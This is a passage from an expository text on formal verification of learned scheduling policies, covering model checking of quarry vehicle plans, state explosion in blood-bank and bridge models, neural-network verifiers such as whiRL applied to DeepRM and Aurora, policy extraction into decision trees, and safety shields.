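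Gu, Enoiu and Seceleanu, in *TAMAA*, planned the quarry with model checking alone. Their tool generates timed automata from a map and a list of tasks, and Uppaal then searches for a run in which the vehicles finish by a deadline. That run serves as a timetable, so it may contain no instruction for what to do when a truck takes longer than expected. A later version fixed this by using Uppaal Tiga to solve the timed game, searching for a policy that covers every eventuality. The researchers also built MALTA, a graphical tool described by Gu, Baranov and colleagues, which generates the formal model from a mission the user configures, so engineers don't have to write the automata by hand.

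### Learning a plan, then verifying it

Exhaustive search has to consider every choice the planner could make, including plainly bad ones. *Verifiable and Scalable Mission-Plan Synthesis for Autonomous Agents* (Gu, Enoiu and colleagues, 2020) instead proposed MCRL (model checking and reinforcement learning), a method that learns a plan from simulated runs and then checks it exhaustively.

MCRL learns a table rather than a neural network. Each row holds a situation, an action and a score. The situation records how many rounds of work are complete, the current task and place, and which tasks the vehicles have finished. The action is a drive to some place or the start of some task. An algorithm called Q-learning fills in the scores, which approach the solution of

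q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a) + γ · max q(s′, a′) ],

where E denotes the expected value, R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. In the 2020 version, a run that completes all tasks at time C in a simulation of length T earns (T − C)². In a simulation of 100 minutes, finishing at minute 60 earns 1,600 points and finishing at minute 80 earns only 400. A run that gets stuck loses a fixed amount.

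A plan with high scores can still be wrong, because nobody can tell when the scores have settled, random simulation can miss rare events, and a reward that mixes speed with safety can make a risky shortcut look worthwhile. Uppaal therefore checks the finished table. Wherever the planner has a choice, Uppaal follows only the action with the highest score, or all of them if several tie. If the table has no row for a situation, it follows every available action. It also follows every possible environment move. This resembles the query loop for platelets, except that durations range over an interval without probabilities, so the answer is yes or no instead of a percentage.

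When a check fails, the counterexample may pass through situations that the table does not cover, and more training may help. It may instead contain a bad action that comes from the table, and then an engineer has to look for a mistake in the reward or the model.

The researchers check whether vehicles do each task in the right place and only after the task before it, which are safety properties. They also check whether the vehicles eventually finish every task, which is a liveness property, and whether they finish within a time limit, which turns it into a safety property, as with the two-unit shelf. In the 2020 version, vehicles must also reach a charging point within a set time of a low-battery warning.

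A deadline is easy to write wrongly. Gu, Jensen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Strategy Synthesis for Multiple Autonomous Agents*, a later account of MCRL, judge whether a plan is complete by checking on every run that

eventually (all rounds are finished **and** the clock is within the limit).

But the timing requirement that they list separately has the form

eventually (**if** all rounds are finished, **then** the clock is within the limit).

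At the start of a run no round is finished, so the "if" part is false and the whole statement is true. Every policy therefore satisfies the formula as printed, including one that leaves all the trucks parked. The published completeness results use the correct form, but a customer who receives a certificate marked "deadline verified" should still ask to see the formula.

Verifying these properties does not prove that the vehicles will avoid hitting each other or a person, because the researchers assume that a separate system correctly avoids moving obstacles. They also assume that each vehicle knows the others' task status, so the proof does not cover a vehicle that acts on an outdated status. They concede that the necessary communication adds overhead and unreliability.

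### How many vehicles each method could handle

The 2020 experiments used a quarry with six places to visit and a laptop with 16 GB of memory. With three vehicles, TAMAA was the fastest method. With four, it took more than five hours, while MCRL took about three minutes. With five, TAMAA ran out of memory. Exhaustive solving of the timed game failed beyond two vehicles. MCRL produced plans for every fleet size tested, up to six vehicles.

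In the later account, Gu and colleagues used a simpler quarry with three places and three tasks, again on a machine with 16 GB, and the game solver got further. They also moved MCRL's learning into Uppaal's own software. The MCRL times below are for the faster of two implementations.

| Vehicles | States explored by exhaustive search | Time for exhaustive search | Time for MCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
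| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.22 seconds | 0.57 seconds |
| 4 | 764,001 | 18.1 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| 5 | 33,312,229 | 53.8 minutes | 38.2 seconds |
| 6 | out of memory | none | 7.9 minutes |

(The published count for three vehicles is "222,88", presumably a misprint for 22,288.)

Adding a fifth vehicle multiplied the number of states by 44 and the time by almost 180. If a sixth multiplied the states by 44 again, there would be about 1.5 billion, and a 16 GB machine would have about 11 bytes for each. The positions, tasks and clocks of six vehicles would not fit in that space without heavy compression.

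MCRL clearly does better, but its advantage is smaller than the 2020 paper suggests. In that paper, Gu and colleagues reported that computing time grew almost linearly with the number of vehicles. In the later figures, adding a fifth vehicle multiplied computing time by 17, and adding a sixth multiplied it by 12. This is still exponential growth, but from a lower starting point. The experiments stopped at six vehicles, so they do not show where MCRL would fail.

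Exhaustive search works much better than MCRL when there are few vehicles and many tasks. With two vehicles and ten tasks, the exhaustive game solver took 3.9 seconds, while MCRL took at least 34 minutes and produced a complete plan in fewer than one attempt in ten. That version of MCRL had very little to learn from because it used only runs in which the vehicles finished every task on time, and random simulations with ten tasks almost never produce such a run. For a company with two vans and many jobs, exhaustive search is probably the better method to try first.

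The third method, MoCReL, handles a more realistic quarry. *Correctness-guaranteed strategy synthesis and compression for multi-agent autonomous systems* (Gu, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) adds tasks that a loader and a truck must carry out together, up to four primary and two secondary crushers, and low batteries that interrupt the work. On a machine with 256 GB of memory, the learned plan passed the check in 41 of 50 test cases. The largest fleet still had six vehicles, so none of these methods has a published result for a fleet of eight, which Volvo sometimes uses.

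MoCReL can fail even with a small fleet. In one case with a single loader, a single truck and two charging points, it found no valid plan after 100,000 training runs and almost two and a half hours. Uncertain task times can also lengthen training more than an extra vehicle does. A case with three vehicles and variable task times took 100,000 runs and nearly five hours, whereas one with four vehicles, more crushers and fixed task times took 5,000 runs and half an hour. When task times vary, the vehicles can finish in many more orders, and each order can create a new situation.

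Another failed case had one loader and three trucks. Tables learned from only 100 to 500 runs completed the job in more than 97% of simulations, but even a table learned from 100,000 runs failed the exhaustive check. A manager who looked only at the simulations would probably have approved the plan. That might have been reasonable, because Uppaal rejects a plan if any combination of durations makes it fail, however unlikely. Policy A on the two-unit shelf likewise failed its liveness check because a patient *could* come every day forever. An engineer has to read the counterexample to find out whether the failure it describes is plausible.

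### Shrinking a plan to the rows it needs

During training, Q-learning records poor actions and situations that the finished plan will never reach, so its table contains many useless rows. MoCReL removes these rows using information that verification already produces. While Uppaal verifies the plan, MoCReL marks each row that supplies the chosen action. If the plan passes, MoCReL deletes every unmarked row, and the remaining table satisfies the same property.

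In the best case, compression shrank the table from 103 MB to 0.05 MB. Gu and colleagues report that in one six-vehicle case, almost 78,000 rows became fewer than 50. However, in the reported results, one very small table grew from 0.02 MB to 0.1 MB. Where compression works, making the policy easier to understand matters more than saving memory, because a site manager can read 50 rows in an afternoon and challenge any that look strange.

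Compression can also remove guidance the fleet needs. Under MoCReL's rules, any available action is permitted in a situation with no row. If a truck breaks down for longer than the model allows, the fleet could end up in a situation whose row has been removed. The full table would have given an action that had worked in simulation, while the compressed table allows any action. No proof covers either case, so the operator needs a separate rule for these situations, such as stopping the vehicles.

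### Why one more blood bank costs so much

If one vehicle can be in 30 states, two can be in 30² = 900 joint states and six in 30⁶ = 729 million. This growth is called state explosion. Each extra vehicle multiplies the total by 30, so storing every state takes about 30 times as much memory.

The platelet model shows how this would affect a supply chain. Its 12.4 billion combinations come from 14 calendar positions (two phases for each day of the week) and 31 possible values for each of the five age classes and the pending order (14 × 31⁶). Most of these combinations cannot occur, mainly because the shelf in Gross's model holds 30 units in total, not 30 of each age.

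Now suppose that several such banks share a calendar and that their stocks vary independently. Spread evenly over the calendar, one bank has about 120,300 reachable states per position in the full model and about 372 under the fixed policy. Any state of one bank can occur together with any state of another at the same calendar position, so n banks have roughly

14 × 120,300ⁿ states in the full model and 14 × 372ⁿ under a fixed policy.

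| Model | States in the full model | States under a fixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| One blood bank (Gross) | 1,684,220 | 5,209 |
| Two blood banks (estimate) | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1.9 million |
| Three blood banks (estimate) | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10⁸ |
| Three bridges (Gross) | 156,579 | 27,856 |

The rows for two and three banks are estimates, since nobody has published such a model. They are likely to be low, because any uneven spread over the calendar raises the total. They also assume that the banks are independent, but independent banks don't need a joint model. If each bank had its own policy and its own patients, an analyst could compute each bank's risk separately and combine the results. The joint model becomes necessary when one policy orders for all the banks, or when they lend each other platelets. Each bank's stock then also depends on what the others hold, which could raise the count further.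 Even then, an analyst can sometimes split the proof between components, if certain conditions hold.

The checker also has to store transitions. In the single-bank chain, a state in the demand phase has about 15 possible successors, so two banks together would have about 15² and three about 15³. Two banks would then need roughly 220 million transitions and three about 1.2 trillion. At 16 bytes each, that is 3.5 GB for two banks and 20 TB for three. A laptop can probably handle two banks under a fixed policy, but three would need either a very large computer or a different method. The full model of two banks has 200 billion states, which is too many for a laptop, so fixing the policy lets a laptop check about one more bank.

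### Three bridges and one budget

A second study by Gross, published in March 2026, has several components that do interact. It concerns bridge maintenance, not supply chains, but its structure is similar to several depots drawing on one budget. Each of three bridges has a condition from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). Every year for 20 years, one neural network chooses a repair level for each bridge. The bridges share a budget of ten units that refills every four years and allows up to 63 combinations of repairs.

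The full model has 156,579 states and 50,915,203 transitions. The chain used to compute the probability that a bridge fails under the trained policy has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions. Fixing the policy removed 82% of the states, a smaller share than for platelets, because bridges deteriorate randomly under any policy.

The number of transitions fell much more, by 99.6%. In the full model, each state needs transitions for every affordable combination of repairs, while in the chain each state needs them for only one combination. About eight transitions per state remain, which fits three bridges that each have two main outcomes in a year (2³ = 8). A fourth bridge would double that number and could multiply the number of states by up to ten.

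Storm could still solve the full bridge model, and it found that the best policy has a failure probability of 0, against 3.5% for the learned one. Gross invented part of the deterioration data, so neither figure describes real bridges, but the model sizes are still informative. With three bridges, an engineer can check every possible policy without first choosing one. With a few more, the full model would become too large to solve before the learned policy's chain did, as with platelets, and the engineer would lose the benchmark that showed the learned policy was imperfect.

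### What the remedies gain and cost

Computer scientists have worked on state explosion for decades, and several remedies are standard. A learned policy weakens most of them.

Symbolic storage describes many states at once instead of listing them. Zones do this for clocks, and decision diagrams, which are compact graphs for evaluating a formula, do it for other variables. The rule "the shelf holds at most 30 units" covers over a million states in one line. The gain can be enormous but depends on regularity. A neural network's orders may not follow any short rule, and a diagram of its behaviour can then be as large as the list it replaces. Checking with zones also works only if the recommended action stays the same throughout each zone, so MCRL and MoCReL keep clocks out of their tables. The resulting plan can meet a deadline but cannot adapt if the fleet is running late.

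Partial-order reduction avoids checking redundant orderings. If six trucks each make one move and no move affects another, the moves can happen in 6! = 720 orders, which pass through 2⁶ = 64 joint states. All the orders end in the same state, so the checker can examine one of them and visit only seven states. But it first has to establish that the moves are independent, which they are not if two trucks are heading for the same crusher. Independence is even harder to establish when the policy takes account of the whole fleet, because its next decision may depend on which truck finished first.

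Equivalent states can be merged when components are identical. If two blood banks are alike, having four units at the first and nine at the second carries the same risk as the reverse, so one state can represent both. Merging would halve the estimate for two banks to about a million states and divide the estimate for three by six, to about 120 million. But the policy must also treat the banks alike, and a network with a separate input for each bank may not. Gross found that the trained bridge policy was most sensitive to the condition of bridge 1 and least sensitive to that of bridge 3. Those bridges differ, so the imbalance may be justified, but it would make merging invalid if the bridges were identical.

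Abstraction goes further and merges states that are not equivalent. This produces an over-approximation, a simplified model that allows every real behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones. On the two-unit shelf, stocks 1 and 2 can be merged into a single state called "some". Under policy A, every step from "some" leads back to "some", so one state is enough to prove that the shelf is never empty. Under policy B, a step leads from "some" to "empty", which suggests that the shelf can be empty after one day. That is false, because the shelf starts with two units and loses at most one a day. The checker finds that this counterexample is impossible, splits "some" back into 1 and 2, which is called refinement, and repeats the check. In a bad case, refinement continues until the model is as large as the original. For probabilities, abstraction usually gives a range instead of a single number,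 and a range as wide as 1% to 40% would be of little use to a blood bank.

The vehicle planners rely on a mild form of abstraction. They train with task times drawn uniformly at random from an interval, then verify with every time in the interval allowed. Gu and colleagues prove that the verification model contains all behaviours of the training model, so a plan that passes the check also works in the training model. The drawback is that a plan may fail the check because of a behaviour that almost never occurs, as the plan that succeeded in 97% of simulations shows.

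Of the remedies, exploring only the states that a fixed policy reaches suits learned schedulers best, because it does not depend on the policy being regular, symmetrical or readable. Combining remedies can work better than using any one alone, but the number of states still grows exponentially. Under a fixed policy, each extra blood bank multiplies it by about 372.

### A new policy needs a new check

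A proof for one policy does not cover its successor, so each retrained policy needs a new check, and larger chains take longer to check. The bridge chain took 51 seconds to build and check, or about 4,450 transitions per second. At that speed, the estimated 220 million transitions for two blood banks would take nearly 14 hours.

A quicker test is sometimes enough. If the model and the property have not changed, and the new policy picks the same action as the old one in every state of the old chain, then the two chains are identical and the old result still holds. For the platelet policy, this test takes at most 5,209 queries. For the six-vehicle plan that MoCReL compressed, it requires comparing the best actions in fewer than 50 situations. If any action differs, the test fails, and the program has to explore whatever new states that action leads to.

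## A computing cluster: proving properties of the scheduler's neural network

A solver that uses a network's weights directly can handle continuous inputs, such as demand forecasts and delivery times, which the platelet query loop cannot. But the network must be fairly small, and each extra future decision included in the analysis can multiply the computation required.

The best-known example among schedulers is DeepRM, a scheduler for computing clusters that Mao and colleagues published in 2016. Its network receives how much processor capacity (CPU) and memory is in use, the jobs waiting in a short queue, and the number of jobs behind them, then starts one of the queued jobs or waits. In the version that researchers verified, the cluster has 10 units of CPU and 10 of memory, and the queue has five places. A warehouse that assigns waiting lorries to loading bays faces a similar problem, but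 the published checks concern computing jobs, so applying them to a warehouse is an inference.

### Turning weights into constraints

A neuron in such a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant to get a number z, and outputs y = max(0, z). Engineers call this function ReLU (rectified linear unit). The neuron is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. For a solver, it becomes the constraint

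(z ≥ 0 **and** y = z) **or** (z ≤ 0 **and** y = 0).

The "or" makes the problem hard. Once the solver assumes a particular state, on or off, for each neuron, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which fast algorithms can solve. But n neurons have 2ⁿ possible combinations of states, and in the worst case the solver has to try them all.

Kazak, Barrett and colleagues say they were the first to apply this kind of verification to deep RL (*Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, 2019). In each query, the solver searches the allowed inputs for one that makes the network violate the requirement. If none exists, the requirement holds for every allowed input.

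Two neurons are enough to write policy A, which tops up the two-unit shelf whenever stock is below 2, as a network:

h₁ = max(0, 2 − s), h₂ = max(0, 1 − s), order = h₁ − h₂.

The policy orders 1, 1 and 0 units when the stock s is 0, 1 and 2, respectively. To prove that it never orders more than one unit, the solver looks for an s between 0 and 2 with h₁ − h₂ > 1. Since 2 − s is never negative in that range, h₁ is always on and only h₂ needs two cases. If h₂ is on, the order is (2 − s) − (1 − s) = 1. If h₂ is off, s is at least 1, so the order is 2 − s, which is at most 1. The order therefore never exceeds 1 for any stock level from 0 to 2, including fractions. Real solvers work in much the same way. They use bounds to determine whether neurons are on or off where they can, and split the rest into cases.

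### Looking several decisions ahead

A single query covers only one decision. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) introduces whiRL, a tool that covers a run of k decisions by placing k copies of the network side by side. Each copy receives one state of the run, and constraints link each state to the next. In the shelf example, this link is the stock equation s₂ = max(s₁ − d₁, 0) + a₁, where a₁ is the first copy's order and the demand d₁ can be anything from 0 to 1. The solver treats the whole chain as one large network.

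This is bounded model checking, which searches for violations in runs of at most k states. Let I(x) mean that x is a starting state and T(x, x′) that x′ can follow x. A run is then

Run = I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ),

where ∧ means "and". With ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", whiRL searches for three kinds of violation, where B marks bad states and G marks good ones:

- **Safety:** Run ∧ [B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ)]. At least one state in the run is bad.
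- **Looping liveness:** Run ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ) ∧ [xₖ = x₁ ∨ … ∨ xₖ = xₖ₋₁]. No state is good, and the last state repeats an earlier one, so the system can go round forever.
- **Bounded liveness:** Run ∧ ¬G(xₗ) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ). From step l to step k, no state is good.

Policy B reorders only when the shelf is empty. With k = 2, the solver finds no violation of "never empty", because one day of demand only reduces the stock from 2 to 1. With k = 3, it finds a violation in the run 2, 1, 0. Finding no violation up to k therefore does not rule out one on the next day.

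Bounded liveness is needed because some systems never repeat a state. Eliyahu and colleagues used it for Pensieve, a learned policy that picks the resolution of streamed video. Pensieve's input includes the number of video segments left, which falls with every decision, so the looping formula could never find a violation. An ordering policy that receives the number of days left in a supplier's contract would have the same problem. The looping formula can also miss violations in systems with infinitely many states, such as a queue that grows without limit.

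If the exact link between states is too complicated, whiRL's users can over-approximate it with a T that includes transitions the real system cannot make, at the usual risk of false counterexamples.

Each copy of the network adds n neurons, so with k copies the worst case rises from 2ⁿ patterns to 2ᵏⁿ. Eliyahu and colleagues list DeepRM's network as having 20 neurons, which gives about a million patterns for one decision and about 10¹⁸ for three. Solvers normally rule out most patterns without trying them, but they aren't guaranteed to.

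### Four properties of DeepRM

Researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem have published three sets of results on DeepRM. Kazak and colleagues tested the network that DeepRM's creators released, and Eliyahu and colleagues tested a retrained one in 2021. Amir, Schapira and Katz returned to DeepRM with an improved tool, whiRL 2.0, in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A small job needs one unit of CPU and one of memory for one time step, and a large job needs the whole cluster for 20 time steps.

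| Situation | Required action | Kazak and colleagues | Eliyahu and colleagues | Amir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cluster half full, five small jobs waiting | Start a job | refuted | unclear | proved |
| 2. Cluster idle, one large job waiting | Start it | proved | unclear | not covered |
| 3. Cluster full, five small jobs waiting | Wait | refuted | refuted | refuted |
| 4. Cluster full, five large jobs waiting | Wait | refuted | refuted | refuted |

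The 2021 whiRL paper reports one proof and three refutations, each of which took several seconds and produced a one-step counterexample. The paper is inconsistent about which property the solver proved. It names property 1, but the result it describes, starting a single large job on an idle cluster, is property 2.

Amir and colleagues' result supports the number. They proved that whenever the queue is full of identical jobs, the network scores "start job 2" above "wait", however busy the cluster is. Five small jobs fill the queue, so the network cannot choose to wait and property 1 holds. They also summarise the earlier proof as being about small jobs, although they describe the cluster as idle rather than half full. The 2019 results match the description, but they concern a different network. Most likely, the number is right and the description is left over from 2019. Amir and colleagues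 do not state that they used exactly the same weights, so only a rerun of the published code could settle the question.

If the number is right, the network can leave the cluster idle while a large job sits in the queue. Because the policy is fixed, the job could wait until something else changes.

The failures on a full cluster may do less harm than they seem to. No job can start there, whatever the network chooses. If the cluster's software ignores an impossible request and lets time pass, the request has the same effect as waiting. Training in a simulator with that rule would also not teach the network to distinguish the two. The fault would matter if the software queued the request or raised an error. As in the platelet study, where impossible orders were replaced, the verification result is hard to interpret without knowing what happens after a bad output.

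Some of the counterexamples may also depend on details irrelevant to scheduling. DeepRM receives the cluster's state as an image, in which many different values can represent the same CPU usage. Kazak and colleagues found that changing values that seemed to serve only for display, and nothing else, could trigger a bad decision. An ordering network that receives product codes as plain numbers could have a similar weakness, and tests on typical inputs might never reveal it.

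Eliyahu and colleagues warn that their refutations do not necessarily show that systems in use are faulty. They retrained DeepRM to always make the same choice in a given state, because whiRL cannot handle random choices. Some of the systems they studied have manual checks that override the network when it makes an obviously bad choice, and more training on better data might have removed some faults. whiRL can in principle include the override rules in T and check the whole system, which is what a customer would want checked.

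### What each extra step costs

The DeepRM checks cover one decision at a time, so they don't show how much computation it takes to verify longer runs. The best evidence on this in the whiRL paper comes from Aurora, a learned policy that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Aurora receives ten past readings of three network statistics, and its neural network has one hidden layer of 48 neurons. The solver could not handle the original activation function, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLU and retrained the network.

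One property requires Aurora to reduce its sending rate eventually if heavy data loss continues. The solver took the following times on a single processor thread:

| States in the run (k) | Time to an answer |
|---|---|
| up to 3 | seconds |
| 4 to 6 | minutes |
| 7 and 8 | hours |
| 9 and 10 | none within 24 hours |

The solver found no violation up to k = 8. Eight copies of the network have 384 neurons and about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ on/off patterns, so the solver must have ruled out nearly all of these patterns without trying them. Each further copy multiplies the number of patterns it might have to check by 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion.

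Verification time depends on more than the length of the run. Another property, that Aurora does not get stuck at one rate in excellent conditions, took only seconds to check even at k = 10. That property fixes the data-loss readings at a single value, whereas the slow one allows any value of 2 or more. Narrower inputs leave more neurons permanently on or off, which probably explains much of the difference.

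A platelet-ordering policy would be much harder to check over the 100 days that matter to a blood bank. The network in Gross's study has 768 hidden neurons, and 100 days include about 71 ordering days, so a chain with one copy of the network per ordering day would have around 54,500 neurons. Eliyahu and colleagues put the limit for verification at tens of thousands of neurons, even for simple questions about a single decision. Solvers have improved since 2021, but the chain would still be very difficult to verify.

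The answer would also be less useful than Gross's, because a solver of this kind can show whether a stockout is possible but doesn't give its probability. Storm found that even the best policy for that model has a stockout probability slightly above zero, so for any policy the solver would return a sequence of very high demands that empties the shelf. It is better suited to requirements that a good policy can always meet, such as "always order something on a Wednesday when fewer than five units are in stock".

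### Proofs that cover runs of any length

Bounded model checking can refute a property but usually cannot prove that it holds for runs of any length, so Amir and colleagues added k-induction to whiRL 2.0. To prove a safety property, the solver first shows that no bad state occurs in the first k states of any run. It then shows that k consecutive states without a violation, wherever the sequence begins, are never followed immediately by a bad state. Together, these results show that no run ever reaches a bad state.

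For policy A on the shelf, k = 1 is enough. The stock starts at 2. If it is between 1 and 2 in the morning and demand is at most 1, the policy orders 2 − s, and the next morning's stock is

s − d + (2 − s) = 2 − d,

which is also between 1 and 2. So the shelf is never empty at the morning count, on any day, and the proof needed only one copy of the network.

For liveness, the solver searches for k consecutive states, starting anywhere, none of which is good. If it finds none, a good state must occur at least once in every k steps. Suppose the property is that policy B eventually places an order if a patient comes every day. The policy can go two mornings without ordering, when stock is 2 and then 1, but by the third morning the shelf is empty and it orders. The query therefore fails to prove the property at k = 2 but succeeds at k = 3. This also proves that the policy orders at least once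 in any three mornings, while liveness only requires that it orders eventually.

If the search does find a sequence, the property may still be true, because the sequence could begin in a state that the real system never reaches, such as a stock level above the shelf's capacity. The tool then raises k and repeats the search. whiRL 2.0 alternates between bounded model checking, which may refute the property, and k-induction, which may prove it, until one succeeds or time runs out.

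With k = 5, Amir and colleagues proved that Aurora eventually slows down under continued heavy loss. The proof took about 4.5 hours and covers runs of any length, whereas the earlier tool had checked the property only for loops of up to eight states. Because Aurora can start in any state, the induction query is the looping formula without the loop condition, and it needed a shorter chain of states than the earlier search.

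They also proved, with k = 1 and in about 20 minutes, that Pensieve eventually avoids high resolutions on a poor connection. The proof assumes that each four-second segment takes 4 to 15 seconds to download. A proof about an ordering policy would need a similar assumption about delivery times.

Another of the proofs is harder to accept. Amir and colleagues report proving in seconds, with k = 2, that Aurora always eventually speeds up in excellent conditions. Eliyahu and colleagues had reported a counterexample to the same property, also with k = 2, in which Aurora keeps slowing down until it reaches the minimum rate. The induction query searches for exactly such a loop of two bad states, so if both teams used the same network and constraints, one result must be wrong. Amir and colleagues write only that the earlier tool could not verify the property. A company that relies on such a proof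 should keep the network file and the exact query so that others can rerun it.

### Finding the point where a property starts to hold

An invariant is a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step. On the shelf under policy A, "stock is between 1 and 2" is an invariant. An invariant that excludes every bad state completes the safety proof without a long chain of copies. Finding such an invariant is difficult, and no algorithm can do it for every system.

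whiRL 2.0 automates part of the search. The user picks an input or output to vary, and the tool repeatedly halves the range to find where the solver's answer changes. To find the highest stock at which policy A always orders at least one unit, the search would try 2 (no), 1 (yes), 1.5 (no), 1.25 (no), and so on towards 1. For Aurora, the same method found within seconds a limit on how sharply the policy can cut its rate in excellent conditions, where it should not cut it at all.

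Amir and colleagues call these limits invariants because they hold at every decision. They guarantee less than the invariant on the shelf, however, since a limit on each cut does not prevent many small cuts in a row.

The limits were still useful for comparing networks. Amir and colleagues trained several versions of Aurora on the same data until they earned similar rewards. Some versions went wrong only when the highest past reading of data loss was at least twice the lowest, while others went wrong above a fixed level. Since networks with similar rewards can go wrong under different conditions, a proof about a retrained substitute may not apply to the original network.

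*Reinfier and Reintrainer* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) uses a similar search during training. The method measures how far the network is from satisfying a property and adjusts the rewards in proportion. Longer training alone may not make a network satisfy a property. When Eliyahu and colleagues checked Aurora after each of seven training rounds, the properties that held at the end already held after the first round, and the others never did. On six standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, networks trained the ordinary way violated the required property in three, while those trained with Yang and colleagues' method satisfied it in all six without lowering the reward. None of the six was a scheduling problem, and Yang and colleagues say their verifier cannot handle randomness over several steps without a simplified model.

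### Ranges of states, and the gap that remains in 2026

The DeepRM properties describe a few specific situations, and somebody had to think of each one. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, call these point properties and criticise them for covering very little of what a policy might encounter. They propose symbolic properties, which compare the policy's actions at two related inputs, both of which can vary over a wide range:

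for every x in X and every allowed change s, f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d.

Here π is the policy, f measures the difference between the two actions, and d is the tolerance. With f(y, z) = |y − z| and small changes in any direction, the formula expresses robustness, meaning that a slightly different demand forecast should not lead to a very different order. With f(y, z) = z − y and an increase in only one input, it expresses monotonicity. For a blood bank, that could be the rule that one more fresh unit in stock never leads to a larger order. An inventory manager can write such a rule without knowing the right order for any particular day.

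The solver again works with two copies of the network, but here they represent two alternatives on the same day. Zangooei and colleagues split the query into smaller ones that compare particular outputs of the two copies. A platelet policy with 31 possible orders has 465 pairs in which the second order is larger than the first. If each pair needed its own query, the 465 queries for a full check of monotonicity could run in parallel.

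Their tool, diffRL, works with several existing solvers. They applied it to video streaming, wireless networks and congestion control, and report finding non-obvious counterexamples of practical importance, as well as limits on what the solvers could handle. They did not test DeepRM or an inventory policy. The contrast with earlier work is also slightly overstated, since Amir and colleagues' result for DeepRM already covered every level of cluster use. But that result still required a queue full of identical jobs, which is rare in practice.

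A symbolic property still concerns individual decisions. A policy that never orders anything is perfectly robust and monotonic, but it lets stock run out. In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues divide the field into step-wise methods, which examine one decision, and multi-step methods, which examine the trajectory that a policy and its environment produce together. They consider step-wise tools the most mature. Only three methods in their main table are multi-step, and two of those give probabilistic guarantees. Multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, so it is hard to say how much it has improved since whiRL.

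Progress on verifying single decisions is easier to measure. In the survey's tests on RL policies, solvers that calculate bounds on each neuron's output scaled better than exact solvers like whiRL's. Newer methods can also map the region of inputs that lead to unsafe actions, instead of returning one example. On one benchmark, an exact map took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method covered about 90% of the region in 0.3 seconds. A blood bank could use such a map to decide when a person should review an order, although an approximate map will miss some dangerous cases.

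### Replacing the network with a rule that people can read

A company can avoid much of this difficulty by running a short rule instead of a neural network. It first trains a network, then records the network's choices in many situations and fits the rule to them. The rule is usually a decision tree made of questions such as "is stock below five?". Kazak and colleagues mention this approach, called policy extraction, as an alternative to verifying the network.

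A decision tree is far easier to check than a neural network. For a tree with 50 possible endings, a solver has 50 cases to consider per decision, compared with up to about a million on/off patterns for DeepRM's 20 neurons. Over three decisions in a row, the tree produces at most 125,000 cases, while the network produces up to about 10¹⁸. The tree's number of cases still grows exponentially with the length of the run, but much more slowly. A human scheduler can also read the tree and object to a branch that makes no sense.

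If the rule is short enough, an engineer can write it in a proof assistant such as Coq and supply a proof, and the software then checks every step. Such a proof can cover any number of jobs or machines, whereas a model checker usually needs a fixed number. However, writing the proof takes skill, and a change to the rule can mean rewriting the proof.

A proof about the extracted rule does not cover the network it imitates. Suppose a decision tree agreed with the platelet policy in 99% of its 5,209 reachable states. The two would still order different amounts in about 52 states, and either order could lead to states that the other policy never reaches. If the hospital keeps running the network because it wastes slightly less blood, it cannot rely on the proof about the tree to protect its patients.

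A solver can check whether the rule and the network always agree by searching for an input on which they differ. Zangooei and colleagues note that their formula can also compare two different policies in this way. For the two-neuron version of policy A and the rule "order one unit if stock is below 2", the solver would return a stock of 1.5, where the network orders half a unit and the rule orders one. If stock always comes in whole units, that counterexample is irrelevant, and restricting the query to 0, 1 and 2 proves that the two are identical. With a large network, a comparison over all inputs may be as hard as verifying the network directly.

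A compromise is to have a network set some of the numbers in a readable formula. In Alibaba's base-stock policy, for example, the network supplies only the target. If the target does not depend on the stock, an extra unit in stock can never increase the order, whatever the network's weights are. This proof takes one line and still holds after any retraining, but it does not show that the target is high enough.

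## A production plant: blocking unsafe actions without understanding the policy

In Alibaba's base-stock formula, extra stock never increases an order, whatever the network has learned. A shield gives that kind of guarantee for any policy, even one with no readable part. It is a separate component that lists the permitted actions for each state, and the policy may pick only from those. An engineer computes the lists from a model of the system and a safety requirement, without needing to look at the policy.

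In 2015, Bloem and colleagues proposed attaching such a component to a running system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to learned policies. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) tested shields on a simulated chemical plant with ten production units. Material moves between the plant's units much as stock moves through a supply chain, although nobody has published a shield for a real supply chain.

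### Finding the states that nobody can rescue

To compute the lists, an engineer treats scheduling as a game against the environment, as the quarry planners did. Here the environment picks demand, flow rates and delays within the model's limits, and the scheduler wins if the system never reaches a bad state. The states from which the scheduler can win whatever the environment does are usually called the *winning region*, a term also used in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021).

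A program finds this region by elimination. It starts with every state that meets the requirement, removes each state in which every action could lead outside the set, and repeats this until nothing changes:

W₀ = all safe states

Wᵢ₊₁ = { s in Wᵢ : some action keeps every possible next state in Wᵢ }

The sets must eventually stop shrinking because there are finitely many states, and the final set is the winning region W. The shield then permits an action if all its possible next states are in W.

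Take a medicine shelf like the earlier one, with at most one patient a day, but let deliveries take longer, so that an order placed on Monday morning arrives on Tuesday evening. The pharmacist can order one unit or none. The shelf holds four units, and it must have at least one unit every morning and never receive a delivery that does not fit. A state is now a pair (s, p), where s is the stock in the morning and p is the number of units due that evening. With demand d and order a, the next state is

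(s − d + p, a).

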